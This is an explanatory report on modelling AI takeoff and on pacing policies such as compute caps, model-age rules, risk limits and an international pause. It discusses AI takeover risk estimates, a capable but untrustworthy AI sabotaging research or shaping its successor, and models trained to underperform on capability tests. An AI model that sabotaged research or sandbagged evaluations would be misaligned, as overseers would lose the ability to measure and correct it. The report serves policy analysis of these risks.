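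| OpenAI | 3.1 in mid-August 2026 | Eight-hour days of AI agents' running time for each day of human work in the research organisation |

The 80% figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company's leaders have also cited 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is a conservative estimate, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

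The 26% figure, from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is closer than the 80% figure to the automation share used in takeoff models. If a researcher chooses an experiment, has Claude write the code and corrects it along the way, the code counts towards the 80% but the work doesn't count towards the 26%. The gap between the two figures therefore gives a rough idea of how much AI-written code still depends on close human direction.

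OpenAI's figure is harder to interpret. An agent might do a person's day of work in an hour, or run all night and produce nothing useful, so 3.1 measures neither the share of work automated nor the speed-up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more informative about what the agents do. It sorts their output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. Agents also succeeded more often at tasks of most lengths, but people still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

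The AI Futures Model needs a measure of research taste, and Anthropic has published one of the few direct tests. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them to choose the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI or the person had chosen better. Anthropic's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked moments when the person's choice left room for improvement. In 127 other cases, where the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The test is better evidence that AI's judgement is improving than that it has reached any particular human level.

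### Why more code doesn't mean proportionally faster research

AI can increase the amount of code much more than it increases useful results. At a research company, the result that matters most is an improvement that makes it into a new model. OpenAI points out that making such an improvement takes many steps, including designing it, building ways to test it at scale and catching bugs during training, and that a failure at any step can delay the rest. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code could therefore correspond to a much smaller increase in improvements, and Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

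Estimates of time saved can also be misleading. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic says the work wouldn't otherwise have happened. The company therefore gained the fixes, but didn't free up four years of someone's time for more valuable work.

Surveys can avoid this problem by asking about work that people would have done anyway. Anthropic did so in March 2026, when it polled 130 research staff about Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, since people often overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised how Anthropic's February risk report had used an earlier staff survey,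 citing the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing.

A controlled trial, in which developers do some tasks with AI and others without, doesn't depend on self-assessment. Cunningham and colleagues cite METR's 2025 trial, which found that AI reduced the productivity of experienced open-source developers. That result is now out of date, and repeating the trial has become difficult. By early 2026, 30% to 50% of the developers taking part said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the trial now tends to underestimate uplift. Surveys tend to overestimate it, and technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

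### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even an accurate measure of uplift doesn't measure overall AI progress, because researchers improve software, while progress also comes from larger training runs. If software accounts for half of progress and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software accounts for two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast.

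Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that the two matter about equally, so that software progress rises with the square root of labour. Under that assumption, AI would have to make researchers work four to nine times as fast for software to improve two to three times as fast. The faster pace also uses up easy improvements sooner, so sustaining it requires a growing uplift in researchers' speed. Cotra therefore guesses that doubling the pace of progress after several months of acceleration requires an uplift of about 10. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

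Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate and offers a guess of 5x instead.

These answers imply different values for the exponent on labour, a parameter that the takeoff models also use. If an uplift of 40 is needed to make software improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, the exponent is 0.25 to 0.3, compared with 0.5 in Cotra's calculation. Davidson and Houlden use almost the same pair of values, 0.3 for extra copies of a researcher and 0.5 for extra speed, so part of the disagreement may be about what uplift means. Cotra means speed, as if a researcher could fit ten days of thinking, reading and talking into each day. If staff who report a fourfold gain mean that they can run four projects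 at once, that gain would speed up software progress less.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is one part of research labour.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly a company's models improve and then ask why. The most detailed attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the twofold acceleration figure that surprised the AI Futures Project. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 staff and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

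Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth and therefore the acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

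METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep competitors from using it. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The doubling deserves more confidence than the explanation for it, because it is at least supported by a published benchmark estimate with a confidence interval.

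The exact multiple matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to research. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July. A measurement with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8 cannot show whether the speed-up was above or below 2.

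### Calibrating the feedback loop

A company could double its pace of progress without the feedback loop being strong enough to sustain further acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop from three elasticities:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

The first term is r, the returns to research effort, which is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort. Research effort covers human labour, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers, with each input's growth weighted by its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r is 1.

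They estimate the last term from the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same, which is an elasticity of 6.5 in their units. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which gives their threshold of 15% more research effort per index point. At that threshold, the 4.5 points from doubling efficiency roughly double research effort, which exactly offsets the greater difficulty of the next doubling.

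Their estimate of the actual gain, 9% per point, relies on one comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. If uplift was about 1x then and has since reached the 4x that staff reported, each point has multiplied it by 4^(1/16), or about 1.09.

This is probably too high as an average, because the fourfold uplift applies to people's own work, and labour is only part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models. With that weight, a fourfold uplift raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. But an upgrade from one recent model to the next probably adds more to research than an upgrade between two early chatbots did, so the latest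 points could be worth much more than the 9% average.

Spending data could provide an estimate that doesn't rely on staff opinion. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much research effort would rise if it ran more of them. For example, with a share of 20%, 1% more AI researchers would add 0.2% to research effort. An older study of the trade-off between training and running AI implies that one index point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Even at 30%, a point would add 15% to research effort only if running AI took up about half of research spending.

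No company has published that share. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to release it, along with their spending on people and experiments, the training compute of models since 2024, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports mandatory, and would add information on how much training runs and experiments slow progress. Data on how researchers spend their time would also be useful, since it shows which tasks people still have to do. Companies already have most of these figures, and publishing a budget share would reveal little about how any particular algorithm works.

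### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The 15% threshold also depends on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Other estimates range from 1.5-fold to 60-fold. The last column below shows the threshold for each estimate if the other terms in the condition stay the same.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Research gain needed per index point |
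|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at small scale | 1.5-fold | 42% |
| Pretraining, at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 18% |
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 15% |
| All of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 13% |
| Capability across many benchmarks | 6-fold | 9% |
| All of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 7% |
| Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 4–6% |

If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, the threshold falls to 9%, the same as the estimated gain. So the conclusion that the loop is still too weak and Tadepalli's result for a software intelligence explosion both depend on which figure for algorithmic progress is right. The threshold would probably fall by less than the table suggests, because the higher estimates cover more recent years and more kinds of research, and research effort measured over the same range may also have grown faster than threefold.

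Much of the variation comes from what researchers count as algorithmic progress. The threefold figure, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, covers only pretraining. Later estimates include post-training, such as teaching models to reason. Epoch AI points out that "algorithmic progress" is something of a misnomer, because better data also reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of performance.

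The sixfold estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, once models score close to the maximum. The paper's method places models and benchmarks on a single scale, so researchers can compare models that never took the same tests and estimate how much less computation a newer model needed to reach the same level as an older one.

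The highest estimates of algorithmic progress measure how fast developers catch up to existing models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares each model that reached a given score with the later model that matched it using the least computation. Critics replied that the result depended heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily beat them on efficiency. Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier, because developers can copy methods and learn from a stronger model's outputs. A takeoff model needs the rate of progress at the frontier, where developers have nobody to copy.

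The low estimates come from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who studied gains that are larger in big training runs, such as those from the transformer. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, this dependence on scale may also be why developers did not correct their rule for balancing model size against training data until 2022, because the mistake may have made little difference until runs became huge.

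If progress depends on scale, developers can't count on it continuing when the stock of chips is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, where A is algorithmic quality and T is training compute:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

With T at 10, raising A from 2 to 10 increases capability from 20 to 100. Raising A further doesn't increase capability until the company gets more computing power. But the historical pattern might also reflect what developers were looking for. They expected more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for and find different improvements.

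Outsiders also have to guess how much computation companies used. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. If a model used a third of the computation that outsiders assumed, its algorithms were three times as efficient as outsiders calculated. Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. His claim favours the higher estimates and suggests that software contributes more than computing power, whereas Davidson and Houlden assume an even split.

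Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. OpenAI had released its own record a month earlier. Loss doesn't reach a limit as quickly as benchmark scores do, and developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, the source of many recent gains in coding and mathematics. Loss records could therefore help settle how fast pretraining is improving, but not the overall pace of AI progress.

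### Testing the models against the past

A modeller can check a takeoff model by starting it several years in the past and comparing its output with what happened, but for the years before 2025 this mostly tests the parts of the model that describe human research. Under Amdahl's law, automating 10% of research labour makes that labour 1.11 times as fast. With a labour exponent of 0.5, software then improves about 5% faster, which would be too small a difference to detect because estimates of algorithmic progress vary severalfold.

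Very different forecasts can therefore fit the same history. Suppose coding uplift was 2 in August 2026, as Kokotajlo estimated. If uplift minus one had doubled every five months, uplift would have been 1.04 two years earlier. If it had doubled every ten months, uplift would have been 1.19. No survey from the time could have reliably distinguished the two cases, and the controlled trial of 2025 fits neither well because it found a slowdown. Yet the Automated Coder would arrive almost two years later in the slower case.

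Progress has also accelerated for reasons other than automation. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers started training models to reason. AI was doing little research then, but someone who fits a takeoff model to those years might attribute the acceleration to automation and predict far too much acceleration later. METR mostly avoided this problem by starting its comparison period in March 2024, so the doubling it found at Anthropic comes on top of the earlier acceleration.

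The estimated size of a recent acceleration depends on when the analyst assumes the new trend began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's estimates from April 2026. Progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6, which was released only two months before Mythos Preview. The larger figure relies almost entirely on one unusually strong model.

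Whether acceleration appears also depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI found it on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. It found none on a fourth, which gives models only five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems and no outside tools. The fourth measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a real acceleration there. If the difference is real, the index scores behind METR's estimate may overstate how quickly AI is improving at the parts of research that are harder to check, which the later stages of takeoff depend on.

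## Comparing policies with a takeoff model

A takeoff model can also estimate how much time a policy would gain. The modeller runs the model without the policy, then again with the input that the policy would affect changed, and compares how long AI spends at each level of capability. Comparing only the dates of superintelligence would miss when the time is gained. A year gained before AI can automate coding delays superintelligence as much as a year gained just before superintelligence, but only the second gives people an extra year to study very capable systems.

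Many current proposals are forms of pacing, which means deliberately controlling when companies develop AI above a given capability level. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice. A model run requires a definite answer, because every rule has to change a particular input:

| Rule | Input that changes |
|---|---|
| Cap on research compute, or a minimum share for customers | Computing power for research falls |
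| Cap on training runs | Effective compute of new models falls, so AI can do fewer research tasks |
| Minimum age for models used in research | The automation share depends on an older, weaker model |
| Minimum share for safety research | Computing power for other research falls |

The last rule also aims to make AI safer, but takeoff models contain no equation for safety. Estimating the rule's full effect requires a second model that relates safety research to risk.

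### Cutting research compute to a tenth

The eight-parameter model that Kwa published at METR is simple enough to show the method with a hand calculation. In his equation, the speed of software progress is proportional to C^c, where C is computing power. At the middle of his ranges, c is about 0.7. If a rule suddenly cuts research compute to a tenth, the speed falls to 0.1^0.7, or about a fifth, of what it was. Across Kwa's full ranges, c runs from 0.52 to 0.88, so the same cut would slow progress by a factor of 3.3 to 7.6.

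The slowdown shrinks as the company buys more chips. If its research compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as Kwa assumes, it returns to its original level after 2.4 years. A stage of progress that would take one year at full speed then takes about 2.6 years, rather than the five it would take without that growth. Longer stages are delayed a little more, but never by more than 2.4 years.

This calculation leaves out the effect on training. If the largest training run also became ten times smaller, new models would be weaker than existing ones until better software and more chips made up the difference. A company could avoid this by keeping its training runs the same size and cutting experiments instead. The slowdown could also be larger than calculated, because in Kwa's model AI labour never runs short and can replace computing power more easily than in the AI Futures Model.

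### When computing power grows more slowly

A permanent reduction in the growth of computing power has a different effect from a one-off cut. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied slower growth in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* because companies may not be able to keep adding computing power at their present pace. A legal limit on growth would change the same input.

They assume that AI's time horizon depends on the effective compute used in training, and that algorithms improve according to the standard growth equation with experiment compute as the only research input. When that compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency grows r times as fast. This gives:

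growth of time horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth of computing power

Here s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. If s and r stay constant, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon. To check whether s is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A constant s of about 0.45 fitted fairly well over four orders of magnitude of compute, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

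They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. AI reaches month-long tasks at a 50% success rate in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI has made less progress towards them when the slowdown begins. The delays also grow if the levelling-off is real, from two years to seven for week-long tasks.

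These figures assume that research labour contributes nothing, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Including human researchers barely changes them, since halving the growth of computing power would still reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. But the study doesn't include AI researchers, whose numbers could grow much faster than human staff. It shows how well a compute limit would work if experiments are the bottleneck. If AI labour can replace many of those experiments, the limit would delay progress less.

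### Reserving compute for customers and safety

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed several rules for American companies and used the AI Futures Model to analyze some of them. The simplest is a temporary pause, in which companies must use all their computing power to serve customers. A less drastic rule would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. The remaining 5% could go to capabilities research.

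Publication would spare regulators from deciding which research is really about safety, because a company that used the safety share to improve capabilities would pay for all the work and give the results to its competitors. But a company might keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less useful. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with about 5% for published safety research and raising the share once the rules work.

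In its simulation, the rule begins when companies reach the Automated Coder. The safety research is assumed to help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so companies effectively keep 10% for capabilities. The size of the cut depends on how much compute they used for capabilities before, which is 66% in an example in Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). In Kwa's equation, going from 66% to 10% would initially slow progress by a factor of about 3.7. If the supply of chips keeps growing at his assumed rate, a takeoff that would take 1.5 years at full speed takes about three years.

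*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a shorter version of the same proposal, estimates that capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Kwa's equation gives a similar result, with one year of progress taking just under two years. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a longer-lasting policy in place.

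### Requiring researchers to use older models

The AI Futures Project also proposes that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In its simulations, progress under this rule is faster than under the compute shares at low capability levels and slower at high ones.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose AI has to pass through four capability steps, and at full speed each takes half as long as the one before. The compute cut makes every step five times as long. Suppose also that each step needs research by the AI from the previous step, so under the age rule no step can take less than nine months.

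| Step | Full speed | Time added by the compute cut | Time added by the age rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 48 months | None |
| 2 | 6 months | 24 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 6 months | 7.5 months |

The compute cut adds most of its delay in the early steps, because those steps would have taken most of the time anyway. If the company keeps buying chips, the later steps slow down even less than in the table. The age rule sets a minimum time for each generation, so it adds delay only once generations would otherwise be shorter than that.

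In reality, companies would keep making progress with their old models, so the rule's effect would grow gradually. Suppose the newest model makes engineers twice as fast (an uplift of 2) and uplift minus one doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimated in August. A nine-month-old model then makes engineers about 1.3 times as fast, so engineers limited to it lose roughly a third of their speed. If the newest model has an uplift of 20, the older one has an uplift of 6.5, and they lose two-thirds of their speed. If uplift minus one is doubling every two months by then, they lose about nine-tenths. The loss would shrink somewhat as slower progress narrowed the gap between old and new models.

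The AI Futures Project prefers to gain time late in takeoff, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research. The age rule would also delay the point when a capable but untrustworthy AI could sabotage research or shape its successor. People who doubt that takeoff will be fast have less reason to oppose the rule, since it would have little downside if they are right.

But one reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal objected that capabilities could build up without real-world evidence about whether the newest models are safe. The reader also pointed out that it would be hard to say when training ends. Each small update to a model could restart the nine months, or a company could argue that the update was too minor to count.

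The choice of baseline affects the two rules differently. If takeoff is faster than in the baseline, the compute shares gain fewer months, while the age rule slows research more. By November, AI was accelerating research more than the August model had predicted.

### From extra time to lower risk

A takeoff model calculates time but not the probability of a catastrophe, so the AI Futures Project adds illustrative probabilities. It supposes that the period from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI would last 1.5 years at full speed and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. In this illustration, a well-run system of risk limits reduces that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project calculates that, with three leading companies, each could incur an average risk of roughly 1% a month.

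These percentages are example judgements that the model didn't produce. The monthly figure also fits only one length of takeoff. If the risks combine like independent chances, three companies at 1% a month reach a total of about 42% after 18 months. But 18 months is the full-speed duration, and pacing is supposed to lengthen it. The project estimates elsewhere that the United States could gain about a year before China caught up, which would make the period 30 months:

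| Length of the period | Monthly risk per company for a 40% total | Total risk at 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.94% | 42% |
| 30 months | 0.57% | 60% |
| 10 years | 0.14% | 97% |

Over 30 months, the limit would have to be about 0.6%. A fixed monthly limit therefore allows more total risk the longer the slowdown lasts. A regulator could avoid this by setting a limit on total risk for the whole takeoff and dividing it over time, with less risk allowed in the early months, when AI is weaker. The calculation assumes risks are independent. If all three companies rely on the same faulty safety method, their risks overlap, and adding up the monthly risks could overstate the total.

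The AI Futures Project considers a risk limit the best of its options if regulators can make it work. Unlike a compute share, it rewards a company for using a safer but less efficient design, or for withdrawing a model that behaves badly. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk. But companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. The assessors would also have to produce precise figures that existing risk reports don't include.

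The economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) explicitly links safety research to risk. A company divides its compute among customers, capabilities research and safety research, and the safety research produces knowledge that makes later AI less dangerous. A regulator tries to minimise the total risk of catastrophe, but it can reduce service to customers only by a limited amount and can delay each capability only until a deadline.

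In Gan's model, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Cutting capabilities research as well improves either result by at most one percentage point. This seems to conflict with the AI Futures Project's proposal, which takes compute from capabilities research and gives most of it to customers. But Gan's deadlines rule out long delays, so the model can't be used to estimate what a decade-long slowdown would achieve. The starting risk and the benefit of safety research are inputs, so the model is more useful for comparing sources of safety compute than for estimating the absolute risk.

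### Evasion and enforcement

Modelers usually assume that companies obey the rule being simulated, but a company required to serve customers could pay one of them to generate training data and send it back, or train on records of customers' work. The AI Futures Project would ban both and let auditors work inside companies. Even during a complete pause, companies could prepare data for later training, and human engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

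Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on research inputs depends on a verified account of how companies use their compute. This includes the age rule, since a company could run its newest model on chips that nobody monitors. Dean and Larsen estimate that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the error matters more under a tight limit. In Kwa's equation, a company that used 21% of its compute when allowed 15% would progress about 1.3 times as fast, while one that used 11% when allowed 5% would progress 1.7 times as fast.

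Auditors also need a definition of capabilities research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They propose a narrower one so that companies can still use compute for safety and serving customers. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let useful capabilities research escape the limit.

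Rules based on models' capabilities avoid some of these accounting problems, but they need a reliable measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Companies might also train models to do badly on tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Companies would cross each limit only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. But a company could stay below a loss limit while continuing to improve its models through reinforcement learning. Kaplan supports work on shared measures.

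The date when a rule takes effect is another input, and it may depend more on law than on technology. The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could require pacing almost immediately. One commenter on its proposal replied that no existing law clearly allows this, and that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years. Another answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. If the policy took four years, the Automated Coder would probably arrive first. Other commenters warned that companies that give auditors access voluntarily could withdraw it just when an audit threatened to restrict training.

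### Foreign rivals

If only American companies slow down, the model must also include the companies that don't. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead over China is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and use algorithms discovered in the United States, so slower American progress would slow them too. Better security could extend the lead by making new models harder to steal.

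Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. In Kwa's equation, nine times the research compute makes progress 4.7 times as fast if everything else is equal. If both countries now use 66% of their compute for capabilities research and the United States cuts its share to 15%, it would still have about twice China's research compute.

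That advantage could disappear if China combined its resources and the United States didn't, an objection Parrack also considers. If three American companies shared the remaining compute equally, each would have about two-thirds as much as a single Chinese programme. The ratio could also change if export controls failed. The national total is therefore a better guide to what the United States could do in an emergency than to whether its leading company would stay ahead.

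### Plan A and its alternatives

A slowdown of many years would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very low would take much longer than the American lead allows. He thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. If negotiations failed, Lifland would favor Plan B, in which the United States develops AI as slowly as it can without losing to China.

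The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the international alternative, Plan A, through a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its publication in July, describing it as a call to slow AI development until the world is ready.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips, control the supply of new ones and inspect each other's data centres. They would raise a shared limit on AI capability, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI was about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems would work on safety under close supervision before anyone built superintelligence.

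The missing 1.5% of chips is one reason not to wait indefinitely. The project's forecasters expect a secret programme to have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the agreement. In Kwa's equation, that makes progress about 11 times slower, so a 1.5-year takeoff would last about 16 years. This is consistent with the estimate of more than a decade that Astral Codex Ten reports. But the calculation assumes that the secret programme's number of chips stays constant and that it gets no help from published research, which Plan A would make much more plentiful.

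The agreement may be more likely to break down than the inspections are to miss a secret project. The forecasters put the chance that a secret project would reach top-expert-dominating AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%, and the chance that the agreement would collapse or seriously weaken at about 50%. A collapse could also leave both sides with far more chips than they had at the start, which might make the later takeoff faster.

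Comparisons of Plan A with other plans rest on judgement. Kokotajlo has estimated a 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A will happen, and a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. A similar comparison from 2025 put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with ten years of international cooperation and 75% with almost no dedicated safety effort. In its intermediate plans, a government secured one to three years for safety work, or a leading company used a lead of two to nine months. In all these estimates more time reduces risk, but no takeoff model produced the percentages.

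### Choices the model can't make

Even an accurate estimate of risk wouldn't show how much risk is acceptable. The AI Futures Project proposes a risk of 1% a month as an example and compares it with American aviation rules, which limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. It proposes the higher figure because it thinks a company might struggle to achieve even that during a rapid takeoff. Someone who considers 1% intolerable could accept every number in the simulation and still support a complete ban.

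Delay also has drawbacks. Astral Codex Ten mentions wars, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent, and expects these to become more important the longer a slowdown lasts. In Gan's model, the best source of safety compute depends partly on how much customers would gain from reaching more advanced AI. The think tank IFP would start pacing only after automated research passed a threshold for severe risk, which someone would still have to choose. It would then move resources towards practical uses of AI or work that makes further automation safer.

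The size of the risk changes how much these choices matter. If a one-year delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, almost any reasonable weighing of benefits and drawbacks favours it. If the same delay lowers the chance from 2% to 1%, the decision depends on how much medical and economic progress a person would give up to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

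## Whether a pause makes the later takeoff faster

If companies stop training stronger models but keep buying chips, they will have far more computing power when they restart than when they stopped. Some opponents of pauses argue that this unused capacity, called an overhang, would make the eventual takeoff faster and more dangerous than if nobody had paused.

### What the argument assumes

The overhang argument has four premises:

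- A policy restricts one input to AI progress, such as large training runs.
- Other inputs, such as chips and algorithms, keep improving.
- The restriction ends suddenly, or someone evades it.
- Companies can quickly turn what has built up into more capable AI.

Any of these can fail. If the policy limits chip production, fewer chips pile up. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that even upgrading a factory is slow, so production can't recover immediately when the limit ends. The restriction might also never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that there is a considerable chance society would impose a lasting ban, in which case an overhang matters only if someone evades the ban.

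The fourth premise is the least certain. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two extreme cases. In one, companies return to the old trend as soon as the restriction ends, so a two-year pause leads to a jump of two years' progress. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so everything happens two years late. The real outcome would probably be somewhere in between.

How much AI progress catches up after a pause depends on how much of it comes from inputs that can build up while development is stopped. Chips can be stockpiled, but companies can't gain experience with training runs, and a company will do better at a huge run if it has recently completed one a tenth of the size. Better AI also brings in revenue, investment, skilled staff and useful data, and it speeds up research. A pause holds back all of these, so AI Impacts considers a full catch-up less realistic than the simple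 argument suggests.

*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* finds no historical examples except partial ones in land speed records and perhaps the US Navy between the world wars. This is only weak evidence that a pause wouldn't make the later takeoff faster, because a good precedent would need a key input that kept growing while development stopped, and few technologies have one.

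### A two-year pause in numbers

If AI research stopped for two years while installed compute grew 2.5-fold a year, companies would restart with 6.25 times as much compute. If research speed is proportional to compute to the power of 0.7, the middle of Kwa's range, research would resume at about 3.6 times its old pace (6.25^0.7).

Slower chip growth reduces the jump. If compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, progress restarts 1.8 times as fast as before, and if nobody adds chips, it restarts at the old pace. Lifting the pause in steps also reduces the jump. Suppose regulators first allow companies only as much research compute as they had before the pause, then raise the allowance fivefold a year. After one year, progress is 3.1 times as fast as before the pause, compared with 6.9 times if companies could use all their compute at once. The allowance takes about 2.6 years to catch up with the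 stock of chips.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* contains a formula for how much of the lost time a company recovers:

e^(gT′) = e^(gT) + e^(gz) × (e^(gδ) − 1)

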